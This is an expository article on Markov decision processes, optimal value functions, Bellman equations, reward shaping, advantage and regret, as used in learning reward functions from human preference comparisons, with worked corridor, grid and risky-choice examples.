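# Optimal value functions and regret in learning rewards from human preferences

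## Decision processes, reward functions and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which programs called agents learn, by trial and error, which actions to take in a sequence of situations. A reward function defines the goal by assigning a number to each step, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward function for chess is easy to write: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals that people recognise when they see them but cannot easily put into a formula. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. This approach, called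 reinforcement learning from human feedback, has since become a standard step in training large language models.

Fitting a reward function to someone's choices between clips requires an assumption about how those choices depend on the reward. Most researchers assume that a person in effect adds up the reward in each clip and tends to pick the larger sum. Others have proposed that people judge clips by how far the actions in them fall short of the best ones available, a quantity known as regret. Measuring regret requires value functions, which give the reward an agent can expect to collect from a given situation onwards. Value functions in turn require a formal description of the task.

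### The decision process

That description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, γ, D₀, r):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s.
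- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward loses in weight for each step of delay.
- D₀ is the probability distribution over start states.
- r is the reward function, and r(s, a, s') is the reward for going from s to s' by way of a.

Some authors write the reward as r(s, a), which is the average of r(s, a, s') over the possible next states. This doesn't change the expected total reward.

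"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and running out of charge and having to be rescued gives a reward of −3. These rewards don't specify when the robot should recharge. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards should define the goal and not how to reach it, because a chess program that also earned reward for taking pieces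 might find ways to take pieces and lose the game.

A policy π is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns to each state a probability π(a|s) for each action, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Once a policy is fixed, the process runs by itself: D₀ supplies a start state, π an action, T a next state, and so on. The return from time t is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

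G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … = r_t + γ G_{t+1}

### When and whether the task ends

The number of terms in this sum depends on the kind of task. Some tasks continue indefinitely, and a discount factor γ below 1 keeps their sum finite. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. Discounting also makes a reward count for more the earlier it arrives. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) contains the same interpretation,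 with a permanent "death" state that gives no reward.

Other tasks last a fixed number of steps, known in advance. The sum is then finite without any discount, so γ can be 1. But the best action may depend on how much time remains. For example, a can-collecting robot with two steps left gains little by recharging. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore lets the policy differ from stage to stage. Alternatively, the state can include the time step, in which case a single policy and value function are enough.

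In a terminating task the length is not fixed, but the episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the exit of a maze. Sutton and Barto treat the terminal state as one that leads only to itself and pays 0 for ever, so that the infinite sum above still applies. Here γ may be 1 as long as every episode does end. Knox and colleagues work mostly in this setting, undiscounted with terminal states. (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a further type, in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step; it plays little part in what follows.)

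The same reward numbers can express different goals in different kinds of task. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and doesn't improve with training. Every escape earns a total reward of 1, however long it takes. A reward of −1 per step or a discount factor below 1 would reward faster escapes more.

Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless discounted task raises the expected return from every state by c/(1 − γ) under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a terminating task, the effect depends on how long the episode lasts. For example, if a robot in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step, adding 2 to each reward gives it 1 for every step it stays inside, so its best policy is never to leave.

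### The values of a policy

The state value V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when it starts in s, takes a first, whatever π would have done, and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E(G₀ | s₀ = s, then π)

Q^π(s, a) = E(G₀ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, then π)

E stands for the average over the randomness in the transitions and in the policy. Averaging Q^π over the actions that π would choose gives back V^π:

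V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s, a)

Because the return is the first reward plus the discounted rest, the values obey a recursion as well:

Q^π(s, a) = E_{s'}( r(s, a, s') + γ V^π(s') )

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the value of each state in terms of the values of its successors. The resulting equations are called the Bellman equations, after Richard Bellman. Terminal states have value 0. There is one linear equation per state, so anyone who knows T and r can solve directly for V^π. The solution is unique when γ is below 1.

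A small grid in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows how values are calculated. The agent moves north, south, east or west at random, each with probability 1/4, and γ is 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Any move from one special square gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a square at the far edge, whose value is −1.3 because the agent is likely to bump into the edge from there. The special square is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), about 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward. Moves from the centre square give no reward, and its four neighbours have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Its value is therefore 0.9 times their average of 0.75, which is 0.7 to one decimal place.

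All these numbers are values under the random policy. A policy that went straight to the special square would give the same squares higher values, and the optimal values are the highest that any policy can reach. We can score a policy with a single number by averaging V^π(s) over start states drawn from D₀.

### Asking people to compare

Everything so far takes r as given. When nobody can write it down, what remains is an MDP without a reward function and a person who can judge behaviour. Christiano and colleagues run a loop of four steps:

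1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy and leaves a record of states and actions.
2. The system cuts segments out of the record, pairs them, and shows each pair to a person as two clips of one to two seconds.
3. The person picks one clip, calls them equally good, or declares that they cannot be compared.
4. A neural network fits a reward function to all the answers so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against that function.

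The steps run in parallel, so contractors are repeatedly asked about new behaviour. They received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to compare each pair, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. To choose the pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on resampled data and asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They call this method crude and found that it made performance worse in some tasks.

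Knox and colleagues define a segment σ as a sequence of |σ| transitions, alternating between states and actions and beginning and ending with a state. It contains no rewards, since the person sees only behaviour. The two segments in a pair have the same length but in general start from different states. The dataset D records each answer as a triple (σ₁, σ₂, μ). The label μ = (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person preferred σ₁, (0, 1) if they preferred σ₂, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. D excludes pairs that the person could not compare.

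### From scores to probabilities

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model of their choices has to be a probability. Suppose that each segment has a score f(σ), left open for the moment. The usual model, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, makes the chance of choosing a segment proportional to the exponential of its score:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp f(σ₁) / ( exp f(σ₁) + exp f(σ₂) )

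where σ₁ ≻ σ₂ means that the person prefers σ₁. Dividing top and bottom by exp f(σ₁) turns this into the logistic function of the score difference:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( f(σ₁) − f(σ₂) ) ) )

If the scores are 3 and 1, the probability of preferring the first segment is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The same formula is called the Boltzmann distribution in physics and the Luce-Shepard choice rule in psychology. The physics version divides the scores by a temperature, and a higher temperature makes choices noisier. Knox and colleagues mostly leave the temperature out because rescaling the reward has the same effect. Doubling both scores in the example, to 6 and 2, raises the probability to 0.98.

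The score still needs a definition, and the usual choice is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment:

f(σ) = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , up to the last transition of σ

With this score, the formula becomes the partial-return preference model. Christiano and colleagues leave out discounting, which they say one could interpret as modeling a person who does not care when things happen in the clip. They add that a discounted sum would be just as reasonable. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, call partial return the dominant preference model, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents it as the standard framework. For language models, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry form as the canonical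 way to train a reward model, with whole responses in place of segments. The logistic formula does not depend on this choice of score, and one could equally use a segment's negated regret.

### Fitting the reward function

Given a candidate reward function r̂, the model assigns a probability to every answer in the dataset. Fitting means adjusting r̂ until the answers that people actually gave are as probable as possible, or, what amounts to the same, until the cross-entropy loss is as small as possible:

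loss(r̂) = − Σ ( μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂) )

The sum runs over all triples in D. In the earlier example with scores 3 and 1, the pair adds −log 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss if the person chose the first segment. If they chose the second, it adds −log 0.12, about 2.13, and fitting will raise the rewards along the second segment and lower those along the first. Under partial return, the loss pushes the rewards of all steps in a segment equally, because each step counts equally in the segment's total. Fitting can therefore distinguish the step that mattered only when similar steps appear in many different segments.

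Christiano and colleagues changed this method in a few ways. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer is random, because people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. The 0.88 then becomes 0.84, and no prediction can exceed 0.95. They also rescaled the learned reward to have mean zero and a constant standard deviation. The loss depends only on differences between sums of rewards, so for segments of equal length, adding a constant to every reward leaves every prediction unchanged, and the data cannot determine where zero lies.

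### True reward and learned reward

The true reward r expresses what the person wants, and the learned reward r̂ is the estimate of r from the data. With real people, r is an assumption because nobody can observe it. Researchers therefore often run experiments with synthetic preferences. They choose r, have a program answer the comparisons according to it, and hide it from the learner, then use it to evaluate the final policy. Christiano and colleagues did this alongside their tests with contractors. They had no r for evaluating a backflip, so they could only judge the result from videos.

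The value functions V^π_r and V^π_r̂ carry the reward as a subscript because a policy π can have different values under r and r̂. Suppose a robot can reach a gate in three steps across a flower bed or in five steps along a path. Its owner's reward r is −1 for each step and −4 for trampling the flowers, so the short cut has a value of −7 and the path −5. If no clip in the dataset showed the flower bed, r̂ may include only the −1 per step, which gives the short cut a value of −3 and leaves the path at −5. An agent trained on r̂ will then cross the flowers, which is optimal under r̂ but 2 points worse than the path under r.

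## The optimal value functions of a reward function

The robot that crosses the flower bed to reach the gate gets −7 under its owner's reward, while the robot that takes the path gets −5. If there is no better route, −5 is the optimal value of the starting state. For any reward function r, the optimal state value V*_r(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from s. The optimal action value Q*_r(s, a) is the highest expected return once the agent has taken action a in s:

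V*_r(s) = max_π V^π_r(s)

Q*_r(s, a) = max_π Q^π_r(s, a)

These definitions take a separate maximum over policies for every state, but in a finite discounted task a single policy attains all of them. The best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so one policy can take a best action in every state. Such a policy is called an optimal policy and written π*.

V*_r and Q*_r depend on the reward, the transitions and the discount factor, not on how any agent behaves. A learned reward r̂ therefore has its own optimal values. For instance, under the r̂ that omits the flowers, the optimal value of the robot's starting state is −3.

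### The Bellman optimality equations

An agent that acts optimally takes the action with the highest Q*, collects a reward and continues optimally from the next state. Leaving out the subscript r, this means:

V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a)

Q*(s, a) = E_{s'}( r(s, a, s') + γ V*(s') )

These are the Bellman optimality equations. They differ from the equations for a fixed policy's value function V^π only in taking a maximum over actions instead of an average. This can change the values a lot. In the small grid with γ = 0.9, the special square that gives a reward of 10 was worth about 8.8 to an agent moving at random. An optimal agent walks straight back to the square, which takes five steps per round, so V* = 10 + 0.9⁵ V*, which gives V* of about 24.4.

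An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that V* does not by itself provide an optimal policy, because the agent must also know the rewards and transitions to work out which action leads to the best combination of reward and next state.

### A corridor and a risky choice

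Suppose that an agent stands in a corridor, d steps from a goal that ends the episode. It can step towards the goal or away from it, every step costs −1, and there is no discount. The shortest route takes d steps, so V* should be −d. To check this against the equations, insert −d for the value of every cell:

Q*(d, towards) = −1 + V*(d − 1) = −1 − (d − 1) = −d

Q*(d, away) = −1 + V*(d + 1) = −1 − (d + 1) = −d − 2

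The larger of the two action values is −d, as required. The value of a step away is 2 lower than that of a step towards the goal, because the agent takes one extra step to move away and another to return. From three cells away, the two values are −3 and −5. If the corridor has a far wall, a step into it leaves the agent in place and has the value −d − 1.

Chance plays no part in the corridor. It does in an example that Knox and colleagues use in one of their proofs, where the agent makes a single choice. "Safe" pays 0. "Risk" pays 11 or −10 with equal probability, and the episode then ends. The values are:

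Q*(safe) = 0

Q*(risk) = ½ × 11 + ½ × (−10) = 0.5

V* = max(0, 0.5) = 0.5

Taking the risk is therefore optimal, even if the agent then loses 10, because Q* averages over all the outcomes that could follow the action. If winning gives 9 instead of 11, Q*(risk) is ½ × 9 − ½ × 10 = −0.5, so the safe action is optimal and V* is 0. Taking the risk is then the worse choice, even if the agent wins.

### Computing the values

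With a fixed policy, the values solve a system of linear equations. The maximum makes the optimality equations nonlinear, so the usual method is to start from a guess V₀ and apply the equation repeatedly as an update:

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a E_{s'}( r(s, a, s') + γ V_k(s') )

This procedure is called value iteration. In the corridor, if every cell starts at 0, the first update sets every cell except the goal to −1. The second leaves the cell next to the goal at −1 and sets the cells beyond it to −2. After k updates, every cell within k steps of the goal has its correct value, and the rest have the value −k.

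Under discounting, value iteration converges from any starting guess. The proof compares two guesses, V and W, whose values differ by at most δ in any state:

1. For a given action, the updates of V and W use the same reward, so they differ only in γ times the average value of the next state. That average differs by at most δ, and the two results by at most γδ.
2. If each action's result under V lies within γδ of its result under W, the highest results also lie within γδ of each other.
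3. One update therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by γ or less. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction.

V* satisfies the optimality equation, so updating it changes nothing. Taking W = V* therefore shows that each update multiplies the error of any guess by at most γ. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that, for action values, the largest error after k updates is at most γ^k times the initial one. For γ = 0.9, 44 updates guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent of its initial size. For γ = 0.99, the same guarantee requires 459 updates.

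The same bound holds for policy iteration, which alternates between computing the values of the current policy and switching to the action with the highest Q^π in each state.

Contraction also implies that the solution is unique. If V and W both solved the equation, an update would leave the difference between them unchanged, but it would also have to shrink that difference by the factor γ, so the difference must be zero. *Fixed Points of the Set-Based Bellman Operator* (2020) cites Puterman's textbook for this argument, and *CertRL* (2020) contains convergence proofs for value and policy iteration written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

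A task can have more than one optimal policy. If the winning payment in the risky choice is exactly 10, both actions have the value 0, and an agent may take either one or choose between them at random. In a discounted task, a policy is optimal if it takes only actions whose Q* equals V*. These policies all have the same value functions, V* and Q*.

### What can fail without a discount

When γ = 1, an update does not always bring two guesses closer together. Suppose an agent can wait, which pays 0 and changes nothing, or leave, which pays −1 and ends the episode. The optimality equation for its single state is V = max(V, −1), which every V ≥ −1 solves. The correct value is 0, which the agent gets by waiting forever. Value iteration gives 0 if it starts at 0, but it stays at 5 if it starts at 5, and it moves to −1 and stops there if it starts at −3.

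The solution −1 is the best value among policies that finish. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) analyzes this situation using costs, which are negated rewards. When no cost is below zero, the lowest cost among policies that finish also solves Bellman's equation. If the cost per step is bounded, it is the largest solution within a certain class of functions. The example fits this result, since its solutions are the costs from 0 to 1, the largest of which corresponds to the value −1. In other finite problems, the true optimum does not solve the equation.

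Acting on the correct values can also go wrong. In the earlier maze, where a robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, every state from which it can escape has V* = 1. A step in the wrong direction also has Q* = 1, because the robot can still escape later. So a policy that always takes an action with the highest Q* may walk in circles forever and get 0.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis identified conditions in 1991 that rule out such cases. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) states them in terms of rewards. A policy is "proper" if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The conditions are that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper deterministic policy has a value of −∞ from some state. Under these conditions, V* is again the only solution, and value iteration finds it.

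The corridor meets both conditions, because an agent that never arrives receives −1 at every step. The maze fails the second, because walking in circles gives zero reward. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes how to handle such loops by subtracting a small ε from the reward of every zero-reward step and studying what happens as ε approaches 0. If waiting has reward −ε in the earlier example, the only solution is −1. In the maze, the same change makes the shortest way out optimal.

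A discount would restore the contraction, but it can change the optimal policy, as *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) notes. For example, an agent that can earn 10 on its tenth step or 5 on its second should wait for the 10 if there is no discount. With γ = 0.9, it should take the 5, which is worth 4.5 at the start, while the 10 is worth only 3.9. A discount is unnecessary if every policy is proper, because the undiscounted update is then a contraction. Otherwise, the update behaves like a contraction if value iteration starts from the values of a proper policy.

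### Optimal value as a function of the reward

Reward learning changes r̂ while the task stays the same, so it helps to know how V* responds to such changes. For a single policy the answer is simple. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the policy's occupancy measure η^π(s, a), which counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum of rewards:

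expected return of π = Σ_{s,a} η^π(s, a) r(s, a)

The weights don't depend on r, so the return is linear in the reward. V* is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies. In a finite task, the maximum can be taken over just the finitely many deterministic policies, because the occupancy measure of every other policy is a weighted average of theirs.

In the risky choice, let w be the winning payment. The safe policy has value 0 and the risky one has value w/2 − 5, so V* = max(0, w/2 − 5). As a function of w, V* is flat up to w = 10 and then rises with slope ½. A maximum of linear functions always consists of straight pieces joined at kinks where the slope increases. V* is therefore convex, which means that the optimal value of an average of two rewards is at most the average of their optimal values. For example, the optimal values for w = 9 and w = 11 are 0 and 0.5, which average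 0.25, but the optimal value for the average payment, w = 10, is 0. The average of the optimal values is higher because an agent that knows which payment applies can take the risk only when w = 11, while an agent that knows only the average has to make the same choice in both cases.

Because optimal values are convex in the reward, errors that average to zero in a learned reward still tend to make its optimal values too high. Suppose the true w is 10 and an estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The estimate is correct on average, but the optimal value computed from it averages 0.25, while the true optimal value is 0. This happens because the maximum tends to select actions whose values the errors have raised.

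*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains proofs that V* is piecewise linear in the reward and never falls when rewards rise. (A corollary there describes it as concave, but the property from which it follows, sublinearity, implies that it is convex.) Another theorem in the same work establishes that two different reward functions cannot have the same V*. This holds for rewards that depend only on the state, since the optimality equation then yields r(s) once V* is known. When rewards also depend on the action, it fails. In the risky choice with w = 11, raising the safe payment from 0 to 0.3 leaves V* at 0.5. It does change Q*, and Q* always determines the expected reward of each action:

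r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E_{s'}( max_{a'} Q*(s', a') )

If no reward changes by more than ε, the return of any policy changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), so V*, the maximum return over policies, also changes by at most that much. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) derives the same bound for Q* from the Bellman optimality equation. With γ = 0.99, errors of up to 0.1 in the reward can change the optimal values by up to 10.

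Optimal policies, unlike optimal values, can change abruptly. As w rises from 9.99 to 10.01, V* rises by only 0.005, but the optimal action switches from safe to risky. Undiscounted tasks have no such general bound on how much values change. In the corridor, errors of at most ε per step change V* by at most εd as long as ε is below 1. Larger errors can make it optimal to stay in the corridor for ever, which makes V* infinite.

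### Scaling and constant shifts

Multiplying every reward by a positive number α multiplies every policy's return, V* and Q* by α. This keeps the order of the actions, so the optimal policies stay the same. A factor of 0 makes every policy optimal. A negative factor reverses the order of the policies, and the new V* need not be the negative of the old one. For example, with w = 11 and all signs reversed, "risk" gives a reward of −11 or 10 and has the value −0.5. The optimal agent takes the safe action instead, so V* is 0 rather than −0.5, the negative of the old V*.

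Adding a constant c to every reward raises the optimal values in an endless discounted task by c/(1 − γ), just as it raises the values of any other policy. With a fixed number of steps and no discount, they rise by c times the number of steps remaining. Neither change affects which actions are best. In the corridor, as in the maze, the agent chooses how many steps to take and so how often it receives c:

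- If c is below 1, each step still costs something. V* is −(1 − c)d, and the agent should head for the goal as before.
- If c is exactly 1, every step pays 0. All policies have the value 0, including those that never reach the goal.
- If c is above 1, each step earns something. Without a discount V* is infinite, because the agent can collect rewards for ever by staying away from the goal.

This is the same reversal as in the maze. A discount keeps the values finite but does not prevent the reversal. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, each step has a reward of 1, so staying in the corridor forever is worth 10, while stepping into the goal is worth 1. Stepping into the goal is the only mistake the agent can make. A step towards the goal from farther away is still worth 10, because the agent can turn round afterwards.

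The reversal happens because the constant c isn't added to the terminal state's reward, which stays 0. In a discounted task, if the terminal state gave a reward of c at every step forever, the values of finishing and staying would rise by the same amount, and the agent would again head for the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add rewards that speed up learning without changing the task. A simple bonus can do damage. Suppose that the agent in the undiscounted corridor gets an extra 3 whenever it enters the cell two steps from the goal. It can then step out of the cell and back in, earning 3 and paying 2 each time, and has no reason to finish. Potential-based shaping prevents this by charging for the exit. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward to

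r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

With Φ = 3 in the chosen cell and 0 elsewhere, the agent in the corridor gains 3 on entering the cell and loses 3 on leaving it. Stepping in and out now earns nothing extra, and the agent still loses 2 each round.

The general proof adds up the extra rewards along a path of n steps, discounting each for its delay. The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the ends remain:

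total shaping reward = γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless discounted task with bounded Φ, the first term vanishes as n grows. In a terminating task it vanishes if Φ is 0 at the terminal states. Every policy then loses exactly Φ(s₀), whatever it does, and so does the best one:

V*_{r'}(s) = V*_r(s) − Φ(s)

Q*_{r'}(s, a) = Q*_r(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so the optimal actions don't change. In the corridor, V* falls from −2 to −5 in the chosen cell and remains −d everywhere else. At d = 3, the agent gets −1 + 3 for stepping into the cell and −5 from there on, which still totals −3.

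Ng, Harada and Russell published the theorem in 1999. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus established a similar result in 1975. The notes add that shaping preserves not only the optimal policies but also how far each policy falls short of optimal, because V* and V^π fall by the same amount. The difference between Q* and V*, known as the advantage, does not change either. If the designer chooses V* as the potential, the new optimal value is 0 in every state.

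Shaping can change which action is optimal if a terminal state has a nonzero potential. In the risky choice with w = 11, suppose that the state after the safe action has a potential of 1 and all other states have 0. The safe action now gives 1, which is more than the 0.5 from the risky action. Because the agent never leaves the terminal state, the 1 is never subtracted. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires in general that whatever shaping remains at the end not depend on the agent's actions. The standard way to meet this requirement is to give every terminal state a potential of 0. The paper also qualifies the common claim that the shaping rewards around a loop cancel out. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the cell with potential 3, steps out and comes back gets a discounted total of −3 + 0.9 × 2.7, or −0.57.

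A constant shift in an endless discounted task is a special case of shaping. If Φ has the same value −c/(1 − γ) in every state, then γΦ − Φ = c. In the corridor, this potential would have to be 0 at the goal and −c/(1 − γ) elsewhere, so the step into the goal would bring a large extra reward that a plain constant shift does not include.

Shaping also has the same effect as starting from a better guess of the values. Value iteration on r' from V₀ = 0 produces the same estimates as value iteration on r from V₀ = Φ, minus Φ at every step. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that agents that learn from experience can similarly start with Φ added to their action values instead of receiving shaped rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions that the behaviour is identical only if the agent's choices don't change when all action values in a state rise by the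 same amount, and that the equivalence may fail for neural networks.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. If a designer knows nothing about the transitions or the original reward, only potential-based shaping and positive scaling are guaranteed to keep the optimal policies the same. Any other bonus changes the optimal policy in at least one task, though it might be harmless in others.

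*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an added reward F preserves the optimal policies for every original reward exactly when all actions available in each reachable state have the same Q* under F alone. This condition can be tested directly when the transitions are known. A constant bonus fails the test in the corridor, where staying is better than finishing under the bonus alone. It passes in a task where every episode has the same length.

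For a particular reward function, changes other than scaling and shaping can also preserve the optimal policy. For example, changing the reward for a step away from the goal from −1 to −3 in one cell of the corridor lowers the Q* of that step from −d − 2 to −d − 4. V* and the optimal policy stay the same, but no combination of scaling and shaping produces this change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

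## Advantage and the quantities called regret

In the corridor without a far wall, a step away from the goal has an action value 2 lower than a step towards it, at any distance. This shortfall is an example of the optimal advantage, the action value minus the state value:

A*_r(s, a) = Q*_r(s, a) − V*_r(s)

V* is the highest Q* in a state, so the advantage A* is 0 for optimal actions and negative for all others. In the risky choice with a winning payment of 11, A* is 0 for the risky action and −0.5 for the safe one.

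An agent can act optimally using only A* by always taking an action with advantage 0. But A* contains no information about how good a state is. Moving one step away from the goal has the same advantage whether the agent starts 3 cells or 300 cells from it, although V* is −3 in the first case and −300 in the second.

Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, used this property to fix a problem with learning Q*. Suppose the corridor is 3 metres long, the agent makes a new decision after every centimetre, and each centimetre costs 0.01. At the far end, Q* is −3 for a step towards the goal and −3.02 for a step away. A neural network that estimates these values with an error of 0.05 may rank the two actions wrongly, even though it captures the differences between states well. The shorter the time step, the smaller the difference between actions, and in continuous time it vanishes. Baird therefore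 had the agent learn V and A separately and divided the advantage by the length of the time step. In the example, this gives −0.02/0.01 = −2, however finely we divide the corridor. With a time step of 1, his two conditions are:

V(s) + A(s, a) = E_{s'}( r(s, a, s') + γ V(s') )

max_a A(s, a) = 0

Taking the maximum over actions in the first equation and applying the second gives the Bellman optimality equation, so in a discounted task V* and A* are the only solution to the two equations.

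Baird tested the method on a simple control problem in which an agent steers a number x towards zero and is penalised by x² plus the square of its speed. With long time steps and no noise, his method learned slightly faster than Q-learning, the standard method for estimating Q*. With noise or short time steps, it learned more than 100,000 times faster. The test was favourable because both methods used formulas with the same form as the true functions and had to learn only a few coefficients.

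### Advantage over the current policy

Many algorithms use a different advantage, which compares an action with the agent's present behaviour:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

V^π is the average of Q^π over actions drawn from π, so A^π averages to zero under π. Unless all the actions π might take have the same Q^π, at least one of them has a positive advantage. A positive A^π means taking the action once and then returning to π is better than following π throughout.

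Suppose the corridor has only three cells before the far wall, and under π the agent steps towards the goal or away from it with probability 1/2 each. The agent then needs 12 steps on average to reach the goal from the third cell. The last column of the table shows how many of those steps, on average, start in each cell.

| Steps from goal | V* | V^π | A* towards | A* away | A^π towards | A^π away | Average visits |
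| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | −6 | 0 | −2 | +5 | −5 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | −10 | 0 | −2 | +3 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 | −12 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 6 |

A step towards the goal from the first cell has an A^π of +5 because it ends the episode in one step, with a reward of −1, while the random agent would need 6 steps on average. The step's A* is 0 because an optimal agent would also take it.

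Policy-gradient methods use A^π. They describe the policy by adjustable parameters and change these in the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. Up to a constant factor, Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, write this direction as

∇V^π(s₀) = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q^π(s, a)

where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the parameters and d^π(s) is the discounted number of visits that π makes to s. The probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, so their rates of change sum to 0. Subtracting V^π(s) from every Q^π(s, a) therefore doesn't change the result, and we can replace Q^π by A^π. In the third cell, this means working with +1 and −1 instead of −11 and −13, which usually makes estimates from a limited number of episodes less noisy. The agent can estimate A^π from its own episodes, whereas A* depends on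 how an optimal agent would continue.

### Four meanings of regret

The word "regret" refers to at least four different quantities in this literature.

| Quantity | Formula | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret of an action | V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = −A*(s, a) | The best action in the same state, with optimal behaviour afterwards in both cases |
| Policy regret | V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) | An optimal policy from the same start state |
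| Cumulative regret | Σ_k ( V*(s_k) − V^{π_k}(s_k) ), for episodes k = 1 to K | An optimal policy in every episode of a learning run |
| Hindsight regret | max_{a'} u(a', ω) − u(a, ω) | The act that would have been best, given what actually happened |

In the third row, s_k is the start state of episode k and π_k is the policy the learner follows in it. In the last row, u(a, ω) is the payoff of act a when the world turns out to be in state ω. If the start state is random, policy regret is an average over D₀.

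The regret of an action is also called the "suboptimality gap" or "action gap", although some authors use "action gap" only for the difference between the best action and the second best. Knox and colleagues use the regret of an action in their model of human preferences.

Policy regret describes a single policy, and cumulative regret adds it up over every episode of learning. Suppose a robot takes 5 steps to the goal instead of 3 in each of its first ten episodes and always takes the shortest route after that. From the eleventh episode on, its policy regret is 0, but its cumulative regret stays at 20.

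Hindsight regret comes from decision theory, where the statistician Leonard Savage popularized it in the early 1950s. Unlike the other three quantities, it depends on luck. In the risky choice with a winning payment of 11, an agent that takes the risk and loses has a hindsight regret of 10, because the safe action would have given 0. An agent that plays safe has a hindsight regret of 11 if the gamble would have won. Averaged over the two outcomes, hindsight regret is 5 for the risky action and 5.5 for the safe one, while regret measured by −A* is 0 and 0.5. Both measures rank the actions the same way. The difference of 5 is how much an agent would gain on average from knowing the outcome in advance, and no policy can avoid this part of hindsight regret.

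The two measures can disagree when a person doesn't know the probabilities or chooses to ignore them. The minimax regret rule, associated with Savage, selects the act whose largest possible hindsight regret is smallest. Here it selects the risk, since 10 is less than 11. It would select the risk even if the chance of winning were only 1 in 10, although the risk would then lose 7.9 on average.

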